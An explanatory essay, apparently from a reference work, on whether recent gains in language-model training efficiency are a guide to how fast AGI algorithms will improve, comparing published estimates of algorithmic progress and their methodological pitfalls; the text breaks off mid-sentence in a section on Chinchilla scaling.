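# Is the pace of recent deep-learning progress a guide to how fast AGI algorithms will improve?

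## What is being extrapolated, and to what

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Nobody can measure progress towards it directly, so forecasters tend to start from how fast existing AI systems have improved. Since about 2012 most of that improvement has come from deep learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the strength of each connection (its weight) in a large network of simple units until the network does well on examples. Today's leading systems are large language models, which use deep learning to read and write text and often handle images and sound as well. Their test scores have climbed quickly, and reaching a given score takes far less computation than it used to. Whether that pace is a guide to how fast AGI algorithms will improve depends partly on what a forecaster means by "pace" and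 "AGI".

Definitions of AGI differ enough to move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses a threshold of AI that could readily perform roughly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the RAND review, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later.

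### How developers train a language model

To train a model, developers first gather text, code and images from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and balance the mix of topics and sources. In pre-training, the stage that has traditionally used the most computation, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in this material, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, called the loss. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not yet work well as an assistant.

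Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers may train it further on chosen examples of good answers, called supervised fine-tuning. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects which answers people prefer. For mathematics and code, where a program can often check whether an answer is right, developers reward correct answers. They used this kind of training to produce recent "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

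At each stage, developers can improve their methods as well as increase the scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of pre-training, uses "algorithm" broadly. The term covers the architecture, or the network's structure, as in the move from the LSTM (an older design that reads text in sequence) to the transformer, which most leading models now use. It also covers the optimizer, which is the rule that turns errors into weight changes; the schedule that sets the size of those changes during training; and how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data.

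Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, due to better algorithms and better data combined. Algorithmic progress, strictly, is only the part that comes from architectures, optimizers and training methods, but many authors use the term for all software progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, calls this usage "probably a bit of a misnomer" in a newsletter essay, because better data may account for most of software progress.

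### Counting improvement in units of compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. It makes a convenient unit because, with the method held fixed, more of it fairly reliably yields a more capable model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use it to put a size on any improvement in method:

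1. Train a model the old way with compute *C* and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the improvement, using the same *C*, and record the higher performance.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that the old way would need to match that higher performance.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*.

If an improved model does as well as an unimproved one trained with five times the compute, the improvement has a gain of 5. An innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss has a gain of 2. By this measure, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates the transformer's gain over other architectures at about 7, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 46.

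The size of the gain depends heavily on the test. Toolformer, a fairly small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions of fact, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had about 20 times the training compute, so the gain on those tests is above 20. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that learned from human examples and preferences, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many standard language tests. They also point out that the figure is relative to a family of models, because the gain has to be measured against a specific older method, the reference algorithm.

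The gain can vary with scale too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines it as a function *f(C)*, where the new method needs only *C/f(C)* compute to match what the old method achieves with *C*. If *f* has the same value at every scale, plotting capability against the logarithm of compute gives two parallel curves, and one number describes the improvement. Otherwise, any single figure for the gain has to come with the scale at which it holds.

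A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a fixed older method. It is the amount of compute someone would need to get an equally capable model the old way. If a laboratory's largest training run uses 4 times as much compute each year, and software progress of 3× a year cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12 times a year, or 144 times in two years. Both inputs are round numbers for illustration. Sarma and colleagues put the growth of frontier training compute since 2010 at four- to sixfold a year, but the uncertainty around published estimates of software progress runs from 1.1× to 300× a year in Epoch AI's collection.

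Forecasts add the growth rates on a logarithmic scale. Fourfold growth in compute is 0.60 powers of ten and threefold growth in software is 0.48, so the laboratory above gains about 1.08 powers of ten, or 12×, a year. Davidson's best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of an AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The laboratory would cross that gap in 3.7 years at 12× a year, or in 8.4 years if compute stopped growing and software progress continued at 3×. Only the second calculation assumes that software progress would be just as fast in a laboratory whose training runs had stopped growing.

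### Three claims about the future

"Progress will continue at the recent pace" can mean at least three things, and arguments often shift from one meaning to another.

In one version of the extrapolation, capability scores keep rising at the recent rate. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed a different measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and Sarma and colleagues add that later data suggest a faster rate. A forecaster can extend such a curve without knowing why it rises. Money, chips, data and ideas have all contributed to the rise, and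 the forecast assumes only that their combined effect stays about as strong, even if the contribution of each changes.

Forecasting that the compute a language model needs for a given capability will keep falling at the recent rate requires stronger assumptions than extrapolating scores. Researchers infer that rate from the release dates, training compute and scores of past models, crediting to software the improvement that growing compute does not explain. Suppose effective compute grew 12× a year and researchers credited a threefold yearly gain to software. That gain might have occurred even with compute frozen, or much of it might have appeared only because training runs kept getting bigger. The difference does not matter for extrapolating scores as long as compute keeps growing. A forecast of efficiency, however, depends on the split between compute and software being right and, if it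 assumes that compute growth slows, on the software gains continuing anyway.

The most ambitious claim is that whatever algorithm eventually produces AGI will improve at the rate seen in language models. This adds the assumption that the algorithm will be related to those behind language models, which Davidson states unusually openly. In his framework, developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up methods within the current paradigm (a family of systems that share a basic way of learning). He also assumes that AGI could have been trained with the ideas of 2020 given enough compute, perhaps an enormous amount, so each later improvement only reduces the amount needed.

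Without that assumption, compute-equivalent gain can't measure progress toward AGI, because it compares two methods at a level of performance that both can reach. If no amount of compute would bring a language model to AGI, then *C′* does not exist, and a threefold yearly gain among language models can't be converted into a share of the remaining distance. A new method might still improve about as fast as language models did once it worked, but that is a conjecture about how research tends to go, and it needs its own evidence.

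Someone can consistently accept one of these views and reject the next. Scores could keep rising through added compute alone while algorithmic efficiency stalls. Language models could also become more efficient at the predicted rate for a decade, and AGI could still come from a different kind of system.

### What has to stay the same

Anyone who extends a trend line assumes that its causes still operate, that the inputs keep growing as they did, and that the metric means the same thing throughout. Sarma and colleagues note that trend extrapolation "assumes continuity" and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

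The causes of progress have already changed once. For most of the past decade, gains came largely from bigger training runs. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Scores kept rising through the change, which gives some support for extrapolating them. The support for extrapolating efficiency is weaker because, as Epoch AI points out, existing estimates do not fully capture improvements in post-training.

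*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the time horizon as dependent on effective compute, and better algorithms as the product of experimental compute, the compute a laboratory spends on trying out ideas. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon. With OpenAI's spending projections, the model puts month-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, whereas simply extending the trend gives 2029. This result depends on the premise, which the paper calls contestable, that compute rather than research labour limits the search for better algorithms. Research labour can't be taken for granted either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence from industries as different as agriculture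 and semiconductors that steady technical progress has needed ever more research effort.

Benchmarks can become less useful for measuring progress over time. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, the best accuracy rose from about 44 per cent in 2020 to over 86 per cent by 2024. Human experts score roughly 90 per cent, so the test has little room left to show improvement. Rising scores can also stop reflecting real improvement if developers tune their models to the test or its questions leak into the training data. METR's tasks avoid the low ceiling of a short exam, but they differ from ordinary work because a program scores them all automatically and none involves dealing with other agents. Even if the trend on these tasks holds exactly, it could overstate how quickly models are getting better at open-ended jobs.

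Sarma and colleagues count Leopold Aschenbrenner, the *AI 2027* scenario and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei among those who rely on the trend. In all three forecasts, continued scaling and AI-assisted research bring AGI soon. Those who reject the trend as a guide to AGI include Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, who think language models lack something essential, and Steven Byrnes, who in *Foom & Doom 1* expects superhuman AI to come from a very different, "brain-like" kind of system. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* grants that AGI may need a new paradigm but still recommends extrapolating from language models, because the new method would most likely start where they stop working and continue "at the same rate".

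If that is correct, or if AGI descends from today's language models and compute and research effort keep growing at their recent rates, the recent pace is a roughly accurate guide to progress in AGI algorithms. It overstates future progress if compute or research effort is about to grow more slowly, or if the measured gains owe much to data chosen with the tests in mind. It understates future progress if AI systems come to do much of the research themselves, or if a new method improves faster than language models have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats slower, steady and much faster progress as all plausible between now and 2030, though this refers to capabilities in general rather than to any future algorithm.

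The remaining possibility is that the recent pace is uninformative because it describes a different kind of system. Forecasters could halve a rate they knew was twice too high, but in this case they would have no way to correct the rate and could only allow for a wider range of dates, both earlier and later.

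## How fast training has become more efficient

Forecasts of algorithmic efficiency start from a yearly rate of improvement, and published estimates of that rate range from 1.7× to about 60×. Most researchers have estimated it from records of past models, in one of two ways. Some pick a score and track the least compute any model has used to reach it. Others fit a statistical model to date, compute and capability. Anson Ho, who led two of the main studies, calls the first approach "lines on a graph" and the second "fancy statistics" in Epoch AI's newsletter, and does not much trust the specific numbers from either.

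### Following the cheapest model that reaches a score

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers from public code and counted the operations each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of the pictures in the ImageNet test. By 2019 the best of the later classifiers, EfficientNet, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet to reach that score, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7× a year. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half the operations.

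Retraining old models under uniform conditions gives cleaner data than most later studies have had, but small choices still change the result. AlexNet had almost finished learning after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. The gain also depends on the task. In English-to-French translation, a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, a gain of about 3.9× a year.

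The estimated rate of progress also depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. In an appendix to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how fast the compute requirement fell at several levels of accuracy on ImageNet. It halved every 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88 per cent, which is a yearly improvement of 2.9× and roughly 250,000× respectively. Probably few models reached 88 per cent, and a trend fitted to only a few points is unreliable.

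Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took the scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and the compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each threshold on the index, in steps of five points, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The slopes were 8.6× a year at a score of 20, 17× at 30, about 30,000× at 45 and 2.1× at 50. Their median is 16×, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement of each threshold is 57×, which the title rounds to 60×.

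Allowing for other evidence, Scher's best guess is that training becomes 20× more efficient each year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×. A comparison of two Qwen models suggests that such rates occur. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and scored higher.

### Fitting compute, capability and date together

A statistical model can use every data point, including models that set no record. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's loss falls as developers add parameters (weights) and training data:

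*L = E + A/N′ᵅ + B/D′ᵝ*

Here *L* is the loss and *E* is the part of it that no amount of scale removes. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants. In an ordinary scaling law, *N′* and *D′* would be the actual number of parameters, *N*, and the actual amount of data, *D*. The paper replaces them with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year of publication, *Y*, counted from a reference year, *Y₀*:

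*N′ = N · exp(p(Y − Y₀))* and *D′ = D · exp(q(Y − Y₀))*

A model published later therefore behaves like a larger model trained on more text. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so effective compute grows at the rate *p + q*. For example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

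Ho and his co-authors fitted about 90 versions of this model to the losses of some 230 language models on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They kept the version that best balanced simplicity with accuracy on language models left out of the fit. In that version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means training became about 2.8× more efficient each year, usually rounded to 3×, with a range of 1.8× to 5.3×.

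The paper also extrapolates to a total gain of about 22,000× between 2014, the date of the earliest model with known compute, and 2023. That is 3.0× a year over nine years. Spread over the dataset's full span, 2012 to 2023, the same gain would be only 2.5× a year, whereas an eight-month halving implies 2.83×. The researchers did not see a gain that large anywhere in their data. They could have observed one directly only if someone in 2014 had trained a language model with thousands of times more compute than anyone was then using.

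Loss on a fixed body of text is a narrow measure of what current models can do, and the best models reach the top of most benchmarks within a year or two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by combining 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Easy benchmarks then separate weak models, hard benchmarks separate strong ones, and the two kinds share a scale as long as enough models have been tested on both. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Capabilities Index.

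They then related capability, *C*, to training compute, *F*:

*C = k · log F + b*

The slope *k* is how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* represents the quality of the software. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three Llama families, because the developers used the same recipe for every model in a family. The average value of *k* was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

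Each of those families contains only four models, and the answer depends heavily on which family is used to estimate the slope. Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. In Llama 3.1, extra compute raised capability less, so more of the overall improvement is attributed to software. Ho and colleagues could not explain why that family differs, and they put the overall range at 1× to 50×. When they tracked the models with the best software (the highest *b*) instead of the most capable ones, the rate rose to 9×. An ordinary regression gave 20×. Their own version of the cheapest-model method gave 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×.

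### The estimates side by side

Ho's best guess in 2026, counting post-training as well as pre-training, is 10× a year. The table's 2020 estimate covers image classifiers up to 2019, and its 2024 estimate covers language models up to 2023. Both periods ended before reasoning models existed.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 (history) | Image classifiers at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7× (44× in total) | None given |
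| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024 (history) | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 1.8–5.3×; 1.5–64× with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, mostly pre-training | 6×; 20× by ordinary regression | 1–50×; 7–40× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, mostly pre-training | 3× | 2–40× |
| Scher, 2025 | Least compute to match earlier models, 2023–2025 | Median 16×; best guess 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
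| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess for all training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The intervals are at 95 per cent unless marked otherwise, except that 1–50× is the range across the Llama families. They mostly overlap, and Ho thinks it unlikely that different methods would all point to gains of several times a year by coincidence. This agreement lends the estimates some support, but less than it would if the studies shared less of their data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released in 2020, and does far better on MMLU. From this direct comparison, Ho estimates a similar gain of 2× to 5× a year.

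### Why the estimates differ

Outsiders often have to estimate how much compute went into a model, and their errors especially distort the method that tracks the models using the least compute. A model whose compute is badly underestimated becomes the record holder and sets the trend. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because of a couple of faulty entries, which Scher then corrected. A very inefficient model can also distort the slope if it is the first to reach a given score, because the later drop in compute then looks too steep. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to pass 45 on the index, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with far less compute, though algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. Similarly, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and matched it with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that month would imply progress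 of 5¹², or about 244 million times, a year.

Benchmarks also introduce errors. New tests favour recent models, whose developers could train them for the skills being tested. Scher's index, for example, gives weight to using software tools over many steps, which hardly any developers trained for in 2023. Ho also lowers his estimate because developers tune their models to the tests, but only slightly, since models do generalise to some extent.

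The studies also treat post-training differently. *Algorithmic progress in language models* leaves it out by design. The 2025 studies include some of its benefits, because their benchmark scores come from finished models, but they mostly lack figures for the compute it used. As a result, recent models appear to have needed less compute than they did. Scher puts the missing compute below 10 per cent of pre-training compute for the great majority of models, with exceptions such as Grok 4. Reasoning models also spend more compute on every answer, which isn't included in training compute. According to Epoch AI's collection, early reasoning models gained roughly 10× on benchmarks of science and mathematics, so how a study handles them can easily change its result several-fold.

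A less obvious problem concerns differences between laboratories. In the 2024 model, software quality depends only on the date, as if every developer in a given year had equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out what happens if that is false. Suppose for simplicity that only the amount of data limits performance. The true relationship is then:

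*ln L = ln B − β ln D − βq(Y − Y₀) − βε*

The last term, *ε*, is how much better or worse a laboratory's methods are than the trend for that date. Researchers cannot observe it, so they fit the equation without it. They calculate the rate of progress, *q*, by dividing the coefficient on the date by *β*, the coefficient on data.

If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the benefit of those methods to data, so *β* comes out too high and progress looks too slow. Both errors reverse if the best laboratories use less data than others. Whitfill finds either pattern plausible. Companies that are good at handling data tend to be good at algorithms too, but a company that already leads because of its algorithms has less reason to pay for a bigger training run.

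To see how much this could matter, Whitfill took the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, invented laboratories of varying quality, and set true progress at 45 per cent a year. The standard method gave an estimate of 16.5 per cent when the correlation between quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much the invented laboratories differ, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure its actual size.

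One piece of evidence on the direction of the real bias comes from experiments that hold the algorithm fixed. They put *β* at about 0.37, whereas the 2024 study got about 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap means the study overstated the growth rate about ninefold. Its eight-month halving time would become six years, or an efficiency gain of about 1.12× a year. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, since the experiments and the study differ in many other ways, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Still, Ho describes the objection to his own paper as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

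Whitfill's argument applies to nearly every estimate drawn from past models. Comparing sizes within a single Llama family avoids part of the problem, because those models share a training recipe, but the slope is then estimated from 12 models. Researchers could better address the problem with experiments that vary the algorithm and the compute separately, as Gundlach and colleagues have done at small scale.

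### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's rates are high partly because they measure catch-up progress, while most AGI forecasts are about frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to what the most capable model can do. Catch-up progress is fairly easy to observe, but measuring frontier progress requires comparing the new model with an old method scaled up until it performs just as well, and usually nobody has scaled up the old method that far.

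Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier. Once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its outputs, which is called distillation. They also know that the goal is reachable and may know something about how the leader got there. These advantages don't help the leader. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ operations, distillation can reproduce the result with less compute, but it cannot make another run of 10²⁵ operations more capable than the model it learns from. Progress at the frontier could conceivably be faster in one respect. If extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns there, matching the gain from a good idea may take an enormous amount of compute. Scher is unsure how strong that effect is on practical tasks.

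Whether to count distilled models depends on which rate one wants to measure. Ho and colleagues removed them from their main analysis, though developers often do not disclose which models are distilled. Scher kept them, reasoning that existing models will normally help to train later ones. Keeping them makes sense for predicting how soon a capability will spread to developers with less money, but it makes the result a poor guide to how soon anyone will first reach AGI.

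In the comments on Scher's post, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that the result depended mainly on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the figures were too high, citing tuning to benchmarks and the hidden compute used for reasoning, but he agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up.

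Scher's and Shah's final forecasts were not far apart. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, 20 times fewer. Shah predicted about 3 × 10²³, nearly 13 times fewer. Scher also expected the index's benchmarks to change over time, which makes the forecasts harder to score.

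### Amodei's 4× and Byrnes's reply

Two other estimates are similar to the eight-month halving time. Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year", and a separate estimate is that the compute needed to run a model of given quality falls about 3× a year. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the three figures agree by accident, because they measure different things.

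Amodei measures efficiency gains in "compute multipliers". An idea with a multiplier of 2 lets a developer achieve a coding score by spending $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. He started with a rate of 1.68× a year from a 2020 paper by his team, which matches the 16-month doubling in Hernandez and Brown. He raised that rate because he thought progress had sped up and because the older figure did not take "efficiency and hardware into account".

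An improvement of 4× a year for seven years would multiply efficiency about 16,000 times. Byrnes cannot find anything like that in the core learning algorithm. He credits the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each fragment of text, with a gain of 2× or 3×. Five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined together give less than 1.5×, and he allows another 2× for changes they did not examine. The combined gain is perhaps 10× since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year, not counting the gains from the transformer itself and from correctly balancing model size and data.

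Byrnes suspects that much of the rest is double-counting. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60 per cent of the time. When it buys more chips, coordinating them gets harder and the figure drops to 40 per cent. Engineers then bring it back to 60, which the company could call a 1.5× gain from better algorithms. Anyone who also counts the new chips as growth in compute has counted the same improvement twice. A similar thing happens when a new chip handles less precise numbers faster and engineers adapt the training method to use such numbers.

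Amodei's wording gives this some support, since he explicitly includes hardware in his figure. The figure may be a fair guess at how quickly the cost of a given result is falling, but a forecaster should remove the hardware gains before multiplying it by the growth in compute. Byrnes is more tentative about the rest of his case and points out that he has no experience training language models, whereas Amodei has a great deal.

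One of Byrnes's commenters pointed out that Amodei had given 4× as the current rate, not the average since 2018. Byrnes changed his wording but doubted that progress had sped up so much, since easy improvements should have been more plentiful in 2020. The commenter thought a larger research workforce might explain some of the speedup.

Another commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and estimated that one of them, an optimizer called Muon, gives a gain of about 2× by itself. A member of the Gundlach team replied that their study stopped in mid-2023 and that they considered several of the later techniques important. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5× to 10× after the first round of comments. The commenter who listed the techniques also collected published figures for the share of chip capacity that large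 training runs use. These ranged from 30 to 55 per cent between 2019 and 2025 with no steady rise, which fits Byrnes's view that such engineering mostly keeps pace with growing clusters.

The commenter's other main example was Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that matched two 2023 model families on a test of common sense with about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes thought better data could explain this, as Gopher's training data had about 20 times more text from books. Because the more efficient model is the older one, the example is better evidence of differences between laboratories than of progress over time, which somewhat supports Whitfill's objection.

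Other commenters disagreed with Byrnes about what to count. One argued that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning belong in the total because they let a small model match a much larger one that has had only pre-training. Another had always taken compute multipliers to include better data. Byrnes accepts that all of these matter but leaves them out of his 10×, along with techniques for handling long documents. His estimate and Amodei's therefore conflict less than they seem to. Byrnes's comes closer to measuring how fast researchers improve the learning algorithm itself, although it multiplies together several guesses.

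As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes attributes about 6× of this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100× comes from software improvements of every kind, which works out to 1.9× a year over seven years. He guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm account for only 5× of that 100×.

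### What the uncertainty does to a forecast

Small differences in a yearly rate compound quickly. The table applies three rates to the previous section's example, in which AGI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of an earlier system.

| Software gain per year | Gain after six years | Years to 10,000×, compute fixed | Years to 10,000×, compute growing 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 64× | 13.3 | 4.4 |
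| 3× | 729× | 8.4 | 3.7 |
| 10× | 1,000,000× | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Over six years, the highest rate produces more than 15,000 times the gain of the lowest, yet all three rates lie within Ho's 80 per cent interval. At 50× a year, the top of that interval, the six-year gain would be almost 16 billion×. If Whitfill's ninefold correction to the 2024 estimate were right, the six-year gain would be 2×.

The choice of rate for software progress moves the arrival date by about two years if compute grows fourfold a year, but by more than nine if compute stays fixed. The software estimate therefore matters most if compute stops growing, and none of the studies covers a period when that happened.

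Forecasters have had little evidence to guide this choice. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, took its base rate of about 2.5× a year from computer vision and added a "domain transfer multiplier" in case progress towards transformative AI ran at a different pace. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast originally had a median of around 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

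Past models provide a rough check on the higher rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the later model's methods should be about a million times more efficient. Ho, whose own best guess is 10×, doubts that changes in architecture and training method alone could produce such a gain, because the two models' algorithms are not that different. If the rate is roughly right, most of the gain must have come from other sources, and he suggests better data and the growth of training compute itself.

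## Efficiency gains that depend on growing compute

Growth in training compute could itself explain a large gain in efficiency if some methods help more in bigger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, tests this idea. They trained small models, changed parts of the method, and tried to account for the 22,000× gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* reported for 2012 to 2023. At the scale of their experiments, they could account for less than 100×. Extrapolating to the scale of a notable 2023 model, they could account for 3,360×, most of it from two changes in method whose efficiency gains grow with compute.

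### Small improvements at a small scale

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or replace one part of a working system and measure how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on web text, swapping in one alternative component at a time. For each version, they retuned the learning rate (the size of the weight changes) and recorded the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach.

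| Part of the method | What it does | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Rescales the numbers inside the network to keep training stable | Before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Optimizer | Turns errors into weight changes | AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Positional encoding | Gives the network the order of the words | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
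| Activation function | Sets how strongly each unit responds to its input | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Varies the size of the weight changes during training | Any of three common schedules | Under 1.05× |

Researchers usually assume that such gains multiply, so that a 2× and a 3× improvement together make 6×. To check this, the team built a "retro" transformer with four components returned to their early forms. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55× more efficient than the retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33×. The team then compared the modern transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, and measured a gain of 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× expected from multiplying the separate gains.

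They explain this by analogy with cars. A Model T engine might run far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't fit it. Judging the modern engine by that test would overrate it. Similarly, putting one old component into a modern network may do more damage than putting all the old components back together. The size of the effect is uncertain. The 1.33× and 7.9× figures come from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9×, which are still below the predictions.

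The researchers did not test three other sources of efficiency, so they took figures for these from other papers. They allowed 2× for the mixture-of-experts design, up to 3× for better data, and about 1.6× for better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into the fragments (tokens) a model reads. Multiplying these by the 7.9× gives about 76×, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000×. The true total is probably lower still, because the interaction experiments suggest that multiplying the gains overstates their combined effect.

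### Transformers pull away from LSTMs

The ablations measured each gain at one scale. To find out whether any of the gains grow, the team trained the modern transformer, the retro transformer and the LSTM at a range of sizes. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million. For each family they fitted a scaling law to the runs that reached the lowest loss for their compute:

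*L = 1.9 + A/Cᵅ*

As before, *L* is the loss, 1.9 is its irreducible part, and *C* is training compute. The exponent *α* describes how quickly extra compute shrinks the reducible part of the loss. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute thus removes about 19 per cent of the modern transformer's reducible loss, but only 14 per cent of the LSTM's.

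The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. If both curves continue to the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the LSTM would need about 77 times as much. Sanderson and colleagues had estimated 20 to 50 times as much for training runs of around 10¹⁹ operations.

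The curves for the modern and retro transformers are almost parallel, and so are those for the two optimizers. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the smaller improvements are worth about the same at every scale. Taken at face value, the difference between 0.093 and 0.089 would raise the modern transformer's advantage from 1.33× to a bit under 3× over a ten-million-fold increase in compute, which is still small compared with the gain from the change of architecture.

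### The Chinchilla correction

The study's other scale-dependent improvement comes from choosing a better balance between model size and training data, with no new component. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a bigger model only by using less data.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on model size. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times more compute would train a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times more data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally, so roughly 10 times each. Developers call this Chinchilla scaling, after a model Hoffmann's team trained. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to three features of the 2020 study: it used small models, left some parameters out of the count, and gave every run a warm-up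 period of the same length.

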